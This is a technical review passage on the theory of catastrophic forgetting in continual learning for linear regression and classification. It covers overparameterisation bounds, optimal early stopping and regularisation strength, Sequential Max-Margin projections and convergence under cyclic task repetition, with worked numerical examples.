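*Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) studies two tasks with n examples each. A small number of hidden features determines the targets exactly, but the model sees only p noisy mixtures of those features, with p much larger than n. The second task keeps the same targets and applies one random rotation to all the inputs. Training starts from zero weights and fits the two tasks exactly, one after the other. When p is large, the rotation makes the two sets of inputs nearly perpendicular, so fitting the second task barely affects predictions on the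 first.

Their theorem requires n ≥ d, p ≥ 20n and enough signal in the observed features. It compares the rise in error on new examples of task 1 with the amount that the model originally learned, measured as the improvement over always predicting zero. With high probability when d is large, this ratio is at most

78√(n/p) / (1 − 72√(d/n) − 18n/p).

If d and n stay fixed, and n is large enough relative to d to make the denominator positive, the bound on forgetting goes to zero as p grows. The error on task 1 may stay above zero, because a finite number of examples limits how well the model learns the task in the first place.

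The constants are too large for the bound to be useful at realistic sizes. With 40,000 examples per hidden feature, the bound guarantees that the model forgets less than 10% of what it learned only if the model has about 1.5 million weights per example. Actual forgetting can be much smaller than the bound. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) reports a simulation with 20 hidden features and 100 examples in which forgetting already declined as the number of weights, p, rose to 2,000.

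The same earlier paper tested neural networks on ten versions of MNIST, each with the pixels shuffled in a different random order. With plain stochastic gradient descent, widening the two hidden layers from 400 to 3,600 units produced a significant fraction of the accuracy gain from two established methods that penalise changes to important weights. Shuffled images are a favourable test, however, because shuffling, like the random rotation in the theorem, makes the tasks nearly perpendicular. Goldfarb and Hand acknowledge the view that such tasks are a best case.

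Overparameterisation does not remove forgetting when the tasks partly overlap. Goldfarb and colleagues rotate only a random fraction α of the dimensions between two regression tasks. With extreme overparameterisation, the worst-case expected forgetting, after dividing by the scale of the data and the solution, is

α²(1 − α)².

Forgetting is zero when the tasks are identical (α = 0) or fully rotated (α = 1), and largest at α = 0.5, where the squared error on the old task is 0.0625. If each task has one example, with an input of length 1 and a target of 1, rotating half the dimensions gives the old and new inputs an inner product of about 0.5. The weights from task 1 therefore predict 0.5 for the new input. To correct this, training adds half of the new input to the weights, which raises the prediction for the old input from 1 to 1.25 and gives a squared error of 0.25², or 0.0625.

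Raising the old score from 1 to 1.25 would do no harm in classification, which penalises only changes towards the wrong label. Regression penalises any change to a correct prediction. The finding that half-similar tasks cause the most forgetting therefore doesn't carry over directly to the example with x₁ and x₂, where forgetting requires a negative inner product.

Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural network classifiers when they shuffled only a central square of each MNIST image. A network with 400 units per layer forgot the most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in the 28-pixel-wide image. In a network with 20 units per layer, fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones.

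### How long to train on each task

If more training on a new task eventually harms the old ones, it may help to train on each task for less time. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) calculates the best amount of training per task for a sequence of T regression tasks. The inputs are random and independent. Each task has its own teacher, a weight vector drawn independently from a shared distribution, and the task's targets are the teacher's outputs plus noise. The model takes N gradient steps of size γ on each task, and its error is the average squared distance from its final weights to the teachers.

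When there are many tasks, the best step size is proportional to

ln T/(NT).

The total movement allowed on each task, Nγ, should therefore shrink almost in inverse proportion to the number of tasks. With the same number of steps, the best step size for 1,000 tasks should be about 3% of the best step size for 10.

The formula balances two sources of error. Let k be the fraction of the distance to the current teacher that the weights typically cover on one task. After T tasks, the squared error left from the starting point is proportional to e^(−2kT), so it shrinks faster when k is larger. But a larger k also makes the final weights depend more on the noise and peculiarities of the last few tasks, and this error grows in proportion to k. Minimising the sum of the two errors gives a k of about (ln T)/(2T), plus a smaller term that depends on the noise. If that term is zero, the weights should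 cover 2.3% of the distance on each of 100 tasks, or 0.35% on each of 1,000.

With this choice, short training works nearly as well as the best penalty on moving away from the previous weights, and it takes much less computation. But it limits forgetting by making the model learn less from each task, so the model may fit a new task poorly right after training on it. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if all the tasks resemble a common average and count equally in the final evaluation.

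When there is no noise and every task has the same teacher, Karpel and Soudry instead recommend unlimited steps per task, because every exact fit brings the weights closer to the one correct answer. Their formula also fails when the teachers vary periodically. If the model is evaluated on tasks from the same phase of the cycle as the last task, the best step size stays finite however many tasks there are, since the model must adapt to the changes.

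Karpel and Soudry tested the formula on MNIST by separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with noisy numerical targets. The best step size followed the predicted scaling in both a linear model and a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, although MNIST images do not have independent features. All of these experiments used the squared loss. They leave logistic regression to future work.

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) made an earlier argument for short training, without relying on noise, in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*. They studied regression tasks in random order that one weight vector can fit exactly. At the time, the best known guarantee for training each task to convergence was an expected loss of order 1/k^(1/4) after k tasks. They proved a rate of (ln k)/k for a suitable fixed number of steps per task. At a typical small step size, this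 means about 16 steps per task for a thousand tasks and 7 for a million. Training less on each successive task achieves 1/k, the best possible worst-case rate.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) has since removed much of the reason to prefer short training in that setting. It proves that training each task to convergence, in random order and starting from zero, gives expected forgetting of at most 10R²‖w\*‖²/k, where R bounds the size of each task's data matrix and w\* is a solution to all the tasks. Stopping early had appeared better largely because the earlier bound for training to convergence was weak. The noise in Karpel and Soudry's model is a stronger reason to stop early.

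Even without noise, separable classification gives another reason to stop training early, because the weights keep moving after they fit the new task. In the example with s = 0.6, the best training time on task 2 is only 16 units if both tasks matter equally. Finding that time requires knowing s, which depends on the old example that the learner no longer has.

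## Weak regularisation as projection onto each task's solutions

Plain training on a new task has no stopping point, because larger weights always lower the loss. A penalty on moving away from the previous task's weights creates one. Evron and colleagues showed in 2023 that even when this penalty is vanishingly weak, the weights move only as far as the new task requires, rather than continuing until the new task erases the old one.

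Let w_prev be the weights that the previous task left. With signed examples, training on the next task finds the w that minimises

(the sum of e^(−w·x) over the task's examples) + (λ/2)‖w − w_prev‖²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The learner starts from zero and solves this problem completely for each task. As λ goes to zero, the direction of the weights after each task approaches that of Sequential Max-Margin, a rule that involves neither a loss nor λ:

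move to the nearest w with w·x ≥ 1 for every example of the new task.

Such a move is a projection onto the task's feasible set. For the first task, the feasible point nearest zero is the shortest feasible vector, so the rule gives the max-margin solution, which agrees with the single-task result of Rosset and colleagues. The theorem holds for almost all datasets. Each task must be separable, but the tasks need not be jointly separable.

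### Why a vanishing penalty still matters

At the minimum, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the loss:

λ(w − w_prev) = the sum of e^(−w·x) x.

Let L = ln(1/λ), which grows without limit as λ shrinks, and measure all weights in units of L, so that w = Lu and w_prev = Lu_prev. Dividing both sides by λL gives

u − u_prev = the sum of αx, where α = e^(L(1 − u·x))/L for each example.

When L is very large, an example whose rescaled score u·x was clearly below 1 would have an enormous α, and the two sides of the equation could not balance. If the score is clearly above 1, α is practically zero, so only examples with a score very close to 1 can have a moderate α. In the limit, these conditions become the KKT conditions for the point in the new feasible set nearest to u_prev.

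The old weights keep their influence because training on the earlier task with the same λ also made their length proportional to L. Rosset and colleagues needed only the direction of the weights, but in a sequence of tasks the length matters too, because a change of a given size alters the direction of a longer weight vector less.

Convergence to the limit is slow. If the first task has one example of length 1, its score should approach L. At λ = 10^(−8), L is 18.4 but the score is 15.7, which is 15% too low. At λ = 10^(−100), the score is still 2.4% too low. After t tasks, the proof bounds the gap between the actual weights and L times the Sequential Max-Margin weights by a constant times t ln L. The number of tasks must therefore be small compared with L/ln L, which is about 6 at λ = 10^(−8) and 42 at λ = 10^(−100).

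### Two tasks in turn

Take the signed examples x₁ = (1, 0) for task 1 and x₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) for task 2. Both have length 1, and they conflict as much as the examples with s = 0.6 in the earlier calculation. When a task has a single example of length 1, the projection adds a multiple of that example equal to its shortfall, 1 minus its score, or does nothing if the score is already at least 1. (This is the Passive-Aggressive algorithm, a method from 2006 for learning from a stream of examples.)

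From zero, task 1 takes the weights to (1, 0). The score on x₂ is then −0.6 and the shortfall is 1.6, so task 2 adds 1.6 times x₂ and takes the weights to (0.04, 1.28). Training then returns to task 1, and so on:

| Task just learned | Weights | Distance to the joint feasible set | Squared hinge loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.04, 1.28) | 1.2 | 0.92 |
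| 1 | (1, 1.28) | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.65, 1.74) | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 1 | (1, 1.74) | 0.26 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.88, 1.91) | 0.16 | 0.015 |

The weights approach the joint max-margin solution, (1, 2), and each projection after the first task multiplies their distance from it by 0.6. After one pass through both tasks, the weights of a penalised run with λ = 10^(−8) point at 87.4 degrees, close to the predicted direction of (0.04, 1.28), which is 88.2 degrees.

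One pass is just enough here, since the score of 0.04 on task 1 is still positive, but it would not be enough with more conflict between the tasks. For a general s, the shortfall on task 1 after n cycles is s^(2n−1)(1 + s), and the classifier gets the task wrong when this exceeds 1. At s = 0.9, it gets task 1 wrong after each of the first three cycles and right from the fourth onward. So claim (b), about repeated passes, can hold even when claim (c), about a single pass, fails.

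### What repetition guarantees

Suppose the tasks are jointly separable. Every joint solution then lies in the new task's feasible set, which is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Moving the weights to the nearest point of a convex set reduces their squared distance to every point in the set by at least the square of the length of the move. So no task ever takes the weights further from any joint solution. Schliserman and colleagues show that a vanishing penalty also leads to projections in homogeneous networks, but this argument fails there because the feasible sets are not convex.

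The same fact limits the norm of the weights. Training starts at zero, at distance ‖w\*‖ from the joint max-margin solution w\*. The weights never get further from w\* than that, so their norm is at most 2‖w\*‖. Any joint solution they reach therefore has at least half the largest possible margin.

How fast they reach one depends on the ratio D = R²/γ², where R is the length of the longest input and γ = 1/‖w\*‖ is the largest joint margin. The same ratio limits the number of mistakes the Perceptron makes, but here R and γ are taken over all the tasks together. In the example above, D is 5.

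Let h be the largest shortfall on any example of any task. Adding h times w\* to the weights raises every score by at least h and gives a joint solution, so the joint feasible set is at most h/γ away. The task with that shortfall has a feasible set at least h/R away. The squared distance to the joint set is therefore at most D times the squared distance to the furthest single task's set. Evron and colleagues prove this inequality with an additional factor of 4, which carries over to their rates.

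If each stage draws one of T tasks at random, the furthest one comes up with probability 1/T, and projecting onto its feasible set removes at least a fraction 1/(4D) of the squared distance to the joint set. After k stages, the expected squared hinge loss on the worst task is at most

D e^(−k/(4TD)).

In a cyclic order, the bound after k stages, counting only whole cycles, is

D e^(−k/(4D)) for two tasks, and 4D e^(−k/(16T²D)) for three or more.

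These bounds shrink exponentially but are loose. In the two-task example, the bound first falls below 1 after 34 stages, while the actual loss was 0.92 after two. For ten tasks with D = 100, the bound needs about 18,400 stages to fall below 1 in random order and 959,000 in cyclic order. Both are upper limits, so the difference does not show that random order is faster. These stage counts are also hard to reconcile with the first theorem, which requires the number of stages, k, to be small compared with L/ln L. Just to make that ratio equal to 18,400, λ would have to be about 10^(−98,600). Evron and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the limit could be improved.

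### Stopping short of the joint max-margin solution

The weights need not converge to w\*. If x₂ is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (−0.6, 0.8), training on either task also raises the score on the other. Task 1 again takes the weights to (1, 0), and task 2 then takes them to (1.24, 0.32). Both scores are now at least 1, so Sequential Max-Margin makes no further changes. The final weights point 12 degrees away from the joint max-margin solution, (1, 0.5), and have only 87% of its margin.

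This result depends on the order of two limits. Evron and colleagues fix the number of stages, take λ to zero, and only then let the number of stages grow. If λ stays fixed at a positive value, each visit to a task adds a little more of its example to the weights. In this two-task problem, these additions slowly turn the weights towards (1, 0.5). The number of cycles this takes grows like a power of 1/λ, so it becomes infinite if λ goes to zero first.

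### A sequence that leads nowhere

When tasks do not repeat, the distance to the joint solutions may hardly shrink, even over infinitely many tasks. Evron and colleagues construct such a sequence in three dimensions. Each task has one example of length 1, and the tips of the examples form a circle slightly above the horizontal plane. A vector pointing straight up classifies all of them correctly. The learner takes the tasks in order around the circle, so each is almost identical to the last. In their simulations, the worst forgetting came close to D, the maximum possible.

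When the circle is at height 1/4, w\* is (0, 0, 4) and D is 16. The weights start 4 away from the joint feasible set, and after one trip around a circle of very many tasks they are still 3.75 away. The squared hinge loss on the worst task is about 14, and the classifier gets 41% of the tasks wrong.

Convexity guarantees only that each move reduces the squared distance by at least the square of the move's length. The weights travel a distance of about 15. If they cover it in 15,000 moves of about 0.001 each, the guaranteed reductions add up to only about 0.015. Small changes from one task to the next therefore don't protect the old tasks, and here they allow the weights to drift this far.

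### The same geometry in regression

Regression has a similar structure without any penalty. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) point out in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* that gradient descent on the squared loss ends at the nearest exact fit, so it projects the weights onto the set of exact fits. This set is flat, like a line or a plane, whereas a feasible set in classification has edges and corners. Flatness gives a stronger guarantee: if the weights converge to a joint solution, it must be the one with the smallest norm.

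Regression lacks the inequality between the joint set and the single sets, however, so convergence to a joint solution can be arbitrarily slow. Forgetting still has a limit. Suppose each of two tasks has one input of length 1, the inputs are at an angle φ, and the shortest joint solution has length at most 1. After n cycles, the squared error on task 1 is at most

(cos φ)^(4n−2) (sin φ)².

After one cycle, the worst angle is 45 degrees, where this equals 0.25. After ten cycles, the worst angle is about 13 degrees, where it equals 0.019. At smaller angles the weights approach the joint solution even more slowly, but the two sets of exact fits are nearly parallel, so a point on one is already close to the other.

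Suppose there are T tasks in d dimensions, with inputs and solution scaled in a similar way. For tasks in cyclic order, the 2022 paper bounds average forgetting after k stages by T² times the smaller of 1/√k and d/k. No cyclic bound can be better than order T²/k. For tasks in random order, the paper's bound is about d/k. A bound of d/k is weak for overparameterised models, where d is very large.

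### Random order without repetition

Later work removed the dependence on d for random orders, and extended the result to classification. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, start from the function

f(w) = ½ (the distance from w to the task's feasible set)².

Its gradient at w is w minus the nearest point of the set. A gradient step of size 1 therefore lands exactly on the nearest point, so learning a whole task is the same as taking one step of stochastic gradient descent on these functions. A theorem about such steps also applies to forgetting if it allows a step size of 1 and covers the final weights. Most existing theorems covered only smaller steps or the average of the weights over all steps. The 2023 paper already gave a guarantee of D/k for that average when tasks come in random order.

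The guarantees for the final weights have improved quickly. The 2025 paper proves that when tasks come in random order, expected average forgetting after k stages is at most 7D/k^(1/4), for any number of tasks and dimensions. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to 1/√k. Both results cover weakly regularised classification, with or without repeated tasks. In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* improved the rate to (1 + ln k)²/k, up to a constant, for classification with tasks drawn independently. Two other results from 2026, with rates of k^(−3/4) and 1/k, apply only to regression because they require linear updates.

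Making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many stages under the first rate, 100 times as many under the second and somewhat more than ten times as many under the third. The third rate is within logarithmic factors of the best possible, but its constant is so large that, for D = 5, it guarantees an average squared hinge loss below 1 only after about 230,000 stages.

These theorems give some support to claim (c). If the learner sees each task on the circle only once, in random order, average forgetting goes to zero as the number of tasks grows. But the guarantee is only for the average. A task with a misclassified example has a squared hinge loss of at least 1, so an average of 0.01 allows misclassified examples in up to 1% of the tasks. Evron and colleagues warn that many benchmarks draw their tasks at random, which may reduce forgetting whatever method is under test. Real tasks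 often change gradually, more like the ordered circle.

### Noisy labels call for a stronger penalty

When labels are noisy, a very weak penalty lets the errors in each new task into the weights. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, found that the best fixed penalty then grows in proportion to T/ln T, where T is the number of tasks. Karpel, Evron and colleagues (November 2026), in *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime*, proved nearly the same scaling for logistic regression. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian, all tasks share one teacher (the weight vector that generates the labels), and the labels are random, with some flipped.

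By this rule, the best penalty for 1,000 tasks is about 33 times the best penalty for ten, which mirrors Karpel and Soudry's rule for shortening the training on each task. With the best penalty, the excess loss on new examples falls like (ln T)/T, and no method can make it fall faster than order 1/T. A penalty on the sum of the absolute changes can exploit a teacher with few non-zero weights, but the excess loss then falls no faster than 1/(ln T)².

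The right penalty strength depends on the planned number of tasks. In the regression model, if the teachers vary from task to task, the average loss at any fixed strength eventually rises as more tasks arrive.

### Changing the penalty from task to task

In the weak limit, only drastic changes to the penalty strength have any effect. Suppose each task's penalty strength is the previous one raised to the power p. With p = 2, the strengths are λ, λ², λ⁴ and so on. Each task then produces weights p times as long as the previous task did, so the old weights shrink by a factor of p relative to the new scale. Evron and colleagues prove that the learner in effect divides its weights by p before each projection.

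With p = 2, the two-task example from the table no longer converges to a joint solution. As the cycles repeat, the weights at the end of each cycle approach (−1/7, 8/7), which misclassifies task 1. Values of p closer to 1 can also prevent convergence to a joint solution. For p = 1.1 and D = 100, there are two tasks for which the weights' distance from the joint feasible set stays at or above about 83% of its starting value, even in the limit.

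Such schedules are extreme, however. In one of the paper's experiments, the penalty falls from 10^(−32) to 10^(−1024) over six tasks. Multiplying the penalty by a constant after each task makes no difference in the limit. If p is below 1, so that the penalty grows, the weights can become more than twice as long as w\*. But in regression without noise, Levinstein and colleagues reach the best possible worst-case rate using penalties of ordinary strength that increase over time.

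Many continual-learning methods instead penalise some changes more than others, using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly predictions on old data depend on each combination of weights. In linear regression, this amounts to penalising the squared change in every old prediction. A joint solution leaves all old predictions unchanged, so it incurs no penalty. Evron and colleagues find that this weighting therefore prevents forgetting completely.

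In classification, the Fisher weighting can fail to prevent forgetting. Suppose task 1 has the signed examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weights after it are (1, 1). The Fisher weighting is then the same in every direction, so the penalty is the ordinary one. If task 2 has the example (−0.6, 0.8), the weights move to (0.52, 1.64), and the score on (1, 0) drops from 1 to 0.52. Moving to (1, 2) would have satisfied both tasks, since it only raises the score on (0, 1), but the penalty penalises raising a score as much as lowering it. With more dimensions than old examples, the learner can often avoid the problem by moving perpendicular to the old data. Evron and colleagues leave open whether some other weighting always prevents forgetting in classification.

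### Stopping early instead of penalising

Stopping early without a penalty can produce the same projections if each task has only one example and training on every task stops at the same small loss ε. Gradient flow moves the weights only along the new example and stops when the example's score reaches ln(1/ε). Dividing by ln(1/ε) makes this score exactly 1, so the move is the projection.

When a task has two examples, early stopping and a vanishing penalty can give different results. Evron and colleagues train first on (10, 1) and then on a task with the examples (−10, 1) and (−15, 0.5). Sequential Max-Margin and training with a vanishing penalty both end at an angle of 163.1 degrees, while early stopping at a loss of e^(−200) ends at 166.8 degrees.

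The difference arises because the result of gradient descent depends on the path the weights take. When training switches to the second task, (−15, 0.5) has the lower score, so it dominates the gradient and moves the weights towards itself. Its score soon overtakes that of (−10, 1), and from then on (−10, 1) supplies nearly all of the gradient. The projection depends only on the starting weights and the final constraints, and at the nearest feasible point only (−10, 1) has a score of exactly 1. Gradient descent also keeps the early displacement caused by (−15, 0.5), because without a penalty nothing removes it before training stops.

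## Repeating the tasks without regularisation

Developers often train on each task for a fixed number of steps, without a regularisation penalty, and then move on whatever the loss. Jung and colleagues analyse this procedure for a linear classifier. For each task, the learner starts from the previous weights and takes K gradient steps of size η on that task's logistic loss. If the learner keeps revisiting M jointly separable tasks, in cyclic or random order, the weights converge in direction to the joint max-margin solution, whereas Sequential Max-Margin can fail to reach it.

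### The limit

After t stages, the weights are

ŵ ln t + a remainder that stays bounded,

where ŵ is the joint max-margin solution. The starting point can be anything. The formula has the same form as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues for a single dataset, and it relies on similar conditions.

The proof gives a more exact leading term, ŵ ln(Kt/M), where Kt/M is the average number of steps that each task has received. Gradient descent on the pooled data has the same leading term after that many steps, so in the long run, seeing only one task at a time puts the learner at very little disadvantage.

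The weights can converge to a direction that is not a linear combination of the tasks' separate max-margin solutions. Jung and colleagues give one task the signed examples (1, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 1), and the other task (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −2). The separate max-margin solutions are (10, 1, 3)/11 and (10, 3, 1)/11, and the joint solution is (1, 0, 0), which is outside the span of those two. In their simulation, the weights first oscillated between the tasks but soon grew along (1, 0, 0).

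On the same data, Sequential Max-Margin converges to (12, 1, 1)/11, which is about 7 degrees from the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0, 0), and has 91% of the largest margin. At that point two of the four examples have a score of exactly 1 and the other two have a score of 13/11. Every constraint holds, so the projections stop. Gradient descent continues because the logistic loss is still positive. The examples with lower scores have larger gradients, which turns the weights towards (1, 0, 0), where all four scores are equal.

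The theorem does not cover this dataset because it requires that only one combination of the support vectors gives ŵ. Here all four examples are support vectors in three dimensions, so many combinations do. Jung and colleagues expect the direction to converge without that condition, as it does for a single dataset.

### Why successive tasks average out

Each visit pulls the weights towards the current task's own solution, but a sequence of visits favours the joint solution because each cycle of updates approximates gradient descent on the pooled loss. The pooled loss is the sum of the tasks' losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. If the weights stayed fixed while the learner computed a whole cycle of updates, K steps on each task would add up to exactly K steps on the pooled loss. The weights actually change after each step, and the gradients change with them, so the proof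 must bound the resulting difference.

Joint separability makes this possible. If φ is the largest joint margin, every signed example has an inner product of at least φ with the joint max-margin direction. A gradient step on any task adds positive multiples of signed examples to the weights, so it moves the weights forward along that direction. The tasks may conflict in other directions, but their gradients cannot cancel completely. A small pooled gradient therefore means every task's gradient is small, so the weights move little during the next cycle and the gradients hardly change.

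Jung and colleagues show that the movement over one cycle differs from K steps along the initial pooled gradient by at most a fraction roughly proportional to ηK. When ηK is small enough, every full cycle lowers the pooled loss, the gradients shrink to zero and all the scores grow without limit. The rest of the argument resembles the one for a single dataset. The support vectors of the pooled data eventually supply nearly all the gradient, and the tasks' contributions over a cycle add up to a multiple of ŵ. A task that contains no joint support vectors eventually contributes almost nothing.

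The examples (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) from the earlier calculations show how the swings shrink. Suppose each example is a separate task and training uses small steps on the exponential loss. After many cycles, both scores are close to ln(0.4ηKJ), where J is the number of cycles. A visit to one task then lowers the other's score by about 1.5/J, which is 0.015 in the hundredth cycle and 0.00015 in the ten-thousandth. In the long run, the length of the visits doesn't affect this figure, because longer visits involve more steps but also produce higher scores and therefore smaller gradients.

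The pooled loss can still rise in the middle of a cycle. Jung and colleagues constructed five tasks with one example each, four close to (1, 2) and one at (1, −2). Even with ten steps of size 10^(−6) per visit, the pooled loss rose during each visit to (1, −2) and fell during visits to the other four tasks.

### How much training each visit allows

For the logistic loss in cyclic order, the theorem requires

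ηK < 2φ² / (σ³(Mφ + σ)),

where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix that contains all the inputs. The condition limits ηK, the total amount of training per visit, so a learner that takes more steps must make each one smaller.

Jung and colleagues use a dataset with six positive examples: (1, 2), (1.1, 1.8), (1.2, 1.9) and their mirror images (1, −2), (1.1, −1.8), (1.2, −1.9). With two tasks, ηK must be below about 0.003. At that limit, the weights' movement over a cycle is within 16% of their movement over K steps on the pooled data. But if training starts from zero, the first round of training on the three upper points lowers the loss on (1, 2) only from 0.693 to 0.682.

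Such short visits make the procedure similar to mini-batch training. With K = 1 it is exactly mini-batch gradient descent, with each task as a fixed batch. It stays similar with a larger K if the steps are very small, because many such steps on a batch have nearly the same effect as one larger step. Evron and colleagues study the opposite extreme, where the learner solves each task completely, which takes more and more steps as the penalty weakens.

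For tasks in random order, the stated condition is η < 8φ²/σ⁴, which is about 0.017 for the six points and does not depend on K. The published proof does not fully support this independence from K. To show that every step lowers the expected pooled loss, the proof relies on the current task being independent of the current weights at all K steps of a visit. After the first step, however, the weights depend on which task the learner is visiting. For the tasks (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the condition allows any step size below 0.625, but 10,000 steps of size 0.1 on either task, starting from zero weights, raise the pooled logistic loss from 1.4 to 4.2. Convergence may still hold, and a limit on ηK like the one for cyclic order would probably repair the proof.

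Longer visits can also work in cyclic order. Suppose two tasks have one example each, both of length 1, with an inner product of −0.9. Each visit lasts 10,000 steps of size 0.1, which makes ηK nearly 50,000 times the theorem's limit. The score on task 1 is −4.9 at the end of the first cycle, −2.7 after the second, −0.8 after the third and 0.6 after the fourth. Sequential Max-Margin also takes four cycles to classify task 1 correctly with the same inner product. By the hundredth cycle both scores are about 9, and a visit to one task lowers the other's score by only about 0.1. With long visits, training therefore behaves much like a series of projections at first, and later becomes much like gradient descent on the pooled data.

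### How fast forgetting vanishes

When tasks repeat in a cyclic order, Jung and colleagues measure forgetting at the end of each cycle and average it over the tasks. If ηK is below half of the cyclic limit, they prove that after J cycles the pooled loss is at most of order (ln J)²/J and the magnitude of the average forgetting is at most of order (ln J)⁴/J². With enough cycles, these rates improve to 1/J and 1/J².

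Forgetting vanishes faster than the loss because it depends on two gradients at once. A small step on task q changes the loss on task p by about −η times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients. Each gradient is a sum of signed examples, weighted by the slope of the loss on each. For the logistic loss, the size of that slope is never larger than the loss itself. If the pooled loss is at most L, a pair of examples with a negative inner product can therefore raise the old task's loss by at most ηL² times the size of that product. Adding up the pairs and the K steps gives

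average forgetting ≤ ηKL²A⁻/M,

where A⁻ is the total size of the negative inner products between examples of different tasks. Pairs with a positive inner product lower the old task's loss instead. If A⁺ is their total, average forgetting is at least −ηKL²A⁺/M.

In the six-point dataset, if task 1 has the three upper points and task 2 has the three lower ones, all nine inner products between the tasks are negative. They range from −2.03 to −3 and sum to −21.6, so A⁻ is 21.6 and A⁺ is zero. The lower bound then rules out any average improvement. In the experiment, which used ten steps per visit, forgetting was positive in every cycle and shrank towards zero.

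Jung and colleagues also divided the points so that the positive products between tasks were large and the negative ones relatively small. For example, putting (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1.1, −1.8) in one task and the rest in the other gives A⁺ = 19.4 and A⁻ = 11.8. When both totals are positive, the bounds allow forgetting of either sign. In their experiment, average forgetting was negative in every cycle, meaning that later training improved performance on the earlier task, and it rose towards zero. The joint max-margin direction is (1, 0) in both experiments, so the division affects forgetting during training but not the limit.

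The proven bound on the loss is too loose to predict how many cycles a learner needs. For the six points and the largest ηK that the rate theorem allows, the bound takes about 7,600 cycles to fall below 4.16, the pooled loss at zero weights. Gradient descent on the pooled data would have a loss of about 0.08 after the same amount of training.

### Tasks that no single classifier can fit

If no linear classifier fits all the tasks together, the pooled logistic loss usually has a single finite minimum. Jung and colleagues prove that the weights can approach this minimum when the tasks are repeated in cyclic order, even if each task is separable by itself. The step size must shrink roughly like (ln J)/J as the planned number of cycles J grows. The squared distance to the minimum after J cycles is then at most of order (ln J)²/J².

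With a fixed step size, the weights keep moving around the minimum. The tasks' gradients sum to zero there, but each gradient is generally not zero, so each visit to a task moves the weights away from the minimum and later visits bring them back.

A classifier can also reach the minimum without solving the tasks. Suppose inputs have one feature, and one task labels the input 1 as positive while another labels it negative. The pooled loss is smallest at w = 0, where both scores are zero. With a small fixed step size, each visit moves w by about ηK/2 towards the current task's label. After many cycles, the classifier gets the latest task right and the other one wrong, so repetition alone does not prevent forgetting when tasks contradict each other.

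### Experiments beyond the assumptions

Jung and colleagues first tested their prediction on three two-dimensional tasks with 100 points each. They trained for 100 cycles with 1,000 steps of size 0.1 per stage, so ηK was more than a million times the theorem's limit. Even so, the angle to the joint max-margin direction shrank and the loss fell towards zero. A run with the tasks in random order behaved similarly.

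In another version, each stage drew 100 new points from the current task's distribution, so the learner almost never saw the same point twice. The weights again turned towards the joint max-margin direction. The learner therefore doesn't need to see the same examples again in this setting, but it still has to return to each distribution. These distributions are also bounded and jointly separable, so a single classifier can fit both the old and new points.

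To test a neural network, Jung and colleagues shifted the positive points so that separating the classes required a bent boundary. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units for 3,000 steps per stage, a length chosen so that the training would not resemble mini-batch training. A network trained on the pooled data classified every point correctly after its first 3,000 steps. The sequentially trained network forgot a lot in the first few cycles, but its forgetting later fell to nearly zero. By then the two networks had almost identical decision boundaries.

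This result is encouraging, but the inputs had only two dimensions and the theorem does not cover the network. Schliserman and colleagues prove that under weak regularisation, convergence from any starting point generally fails for models that are nonlinear in their weights.

In the last experiment, Jung and colleagues set out to test the theorem for tasks that are not jointly separable. They trained a linear model on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles, divided into three tasks of 512 images. Training ran for 1,350 cycles, with 50 steps per stage and a step size of 0.01. They compared the weights with those of a model trained on the pooled images for 200,000 steps. The distance between the two sets of weights came close to zero but did not reach it. They attribute the gap to the pooled model, whose loss was still falling.

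That loss may have kept falling for a simpler reason. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, twice the number of images in the experiment. Unless preprocessing removed most of these features, some linear classifier almost certainly fits all 1,536 images, in which case the pooled loss has no minimum at any finite weights. The experiment still shows that sequential and pooled training can lead to similar weights on real images, but it probably does not test tasks that conflict.

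### What the returning data contribute

Revisiting each task's data is arguably what prevents forgetting here, as stored examples do in replay. The implicit bias determines which joint solution the learner approaches, but only the repeated visits keep task 1 in the pooled loss. If they stop, the weights eventually turn towards the other tasks' solution.

Evron and colleagues reply that tasks do recur in many real streams. A game-playing agent returns to similar levels, and a virtual assistant supports its customers' daily routines. A guarantee for plain gradient descent is useful there because the developer needs neither stored data nor a special algorithm. It is much less useful to a developer who fine-tunes a model once on a private dataset and then loses access to it. The theorem also requires every task to keep coming back, so it does not protect a rare task that has disappeared, even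 if most others return often.

Repetition nevertheless gives the old task more than brief protection. The earlier examples, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), illustrate this when the learner takes small steps on the exponential loss and trains for 1,000 units of time on each task. If it completes all of task 1 before task 2, it misclassifies task 1 after a further 600 or so units on task 2. If it instead divides the same training into many short, alternating visits, both scores reach about 6, and it then takes about 8.7 million further units on task 2 alone before the learner misclassifies task 1. The alternating visits have moved the weights close to the joint max-margin direction, and training on task 2 turns them away from it slowly.

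These results don't show that one pass is enough. The convergence theorem describes what happens as the number of stages goes to infinity, and the bounds for a finite number of cycles become informative only after many cycles. The limit on ηK also makes the theorem nearly irrelevant to a single pass, because a learner trained within that limit may learn very little on its first visit to a task.

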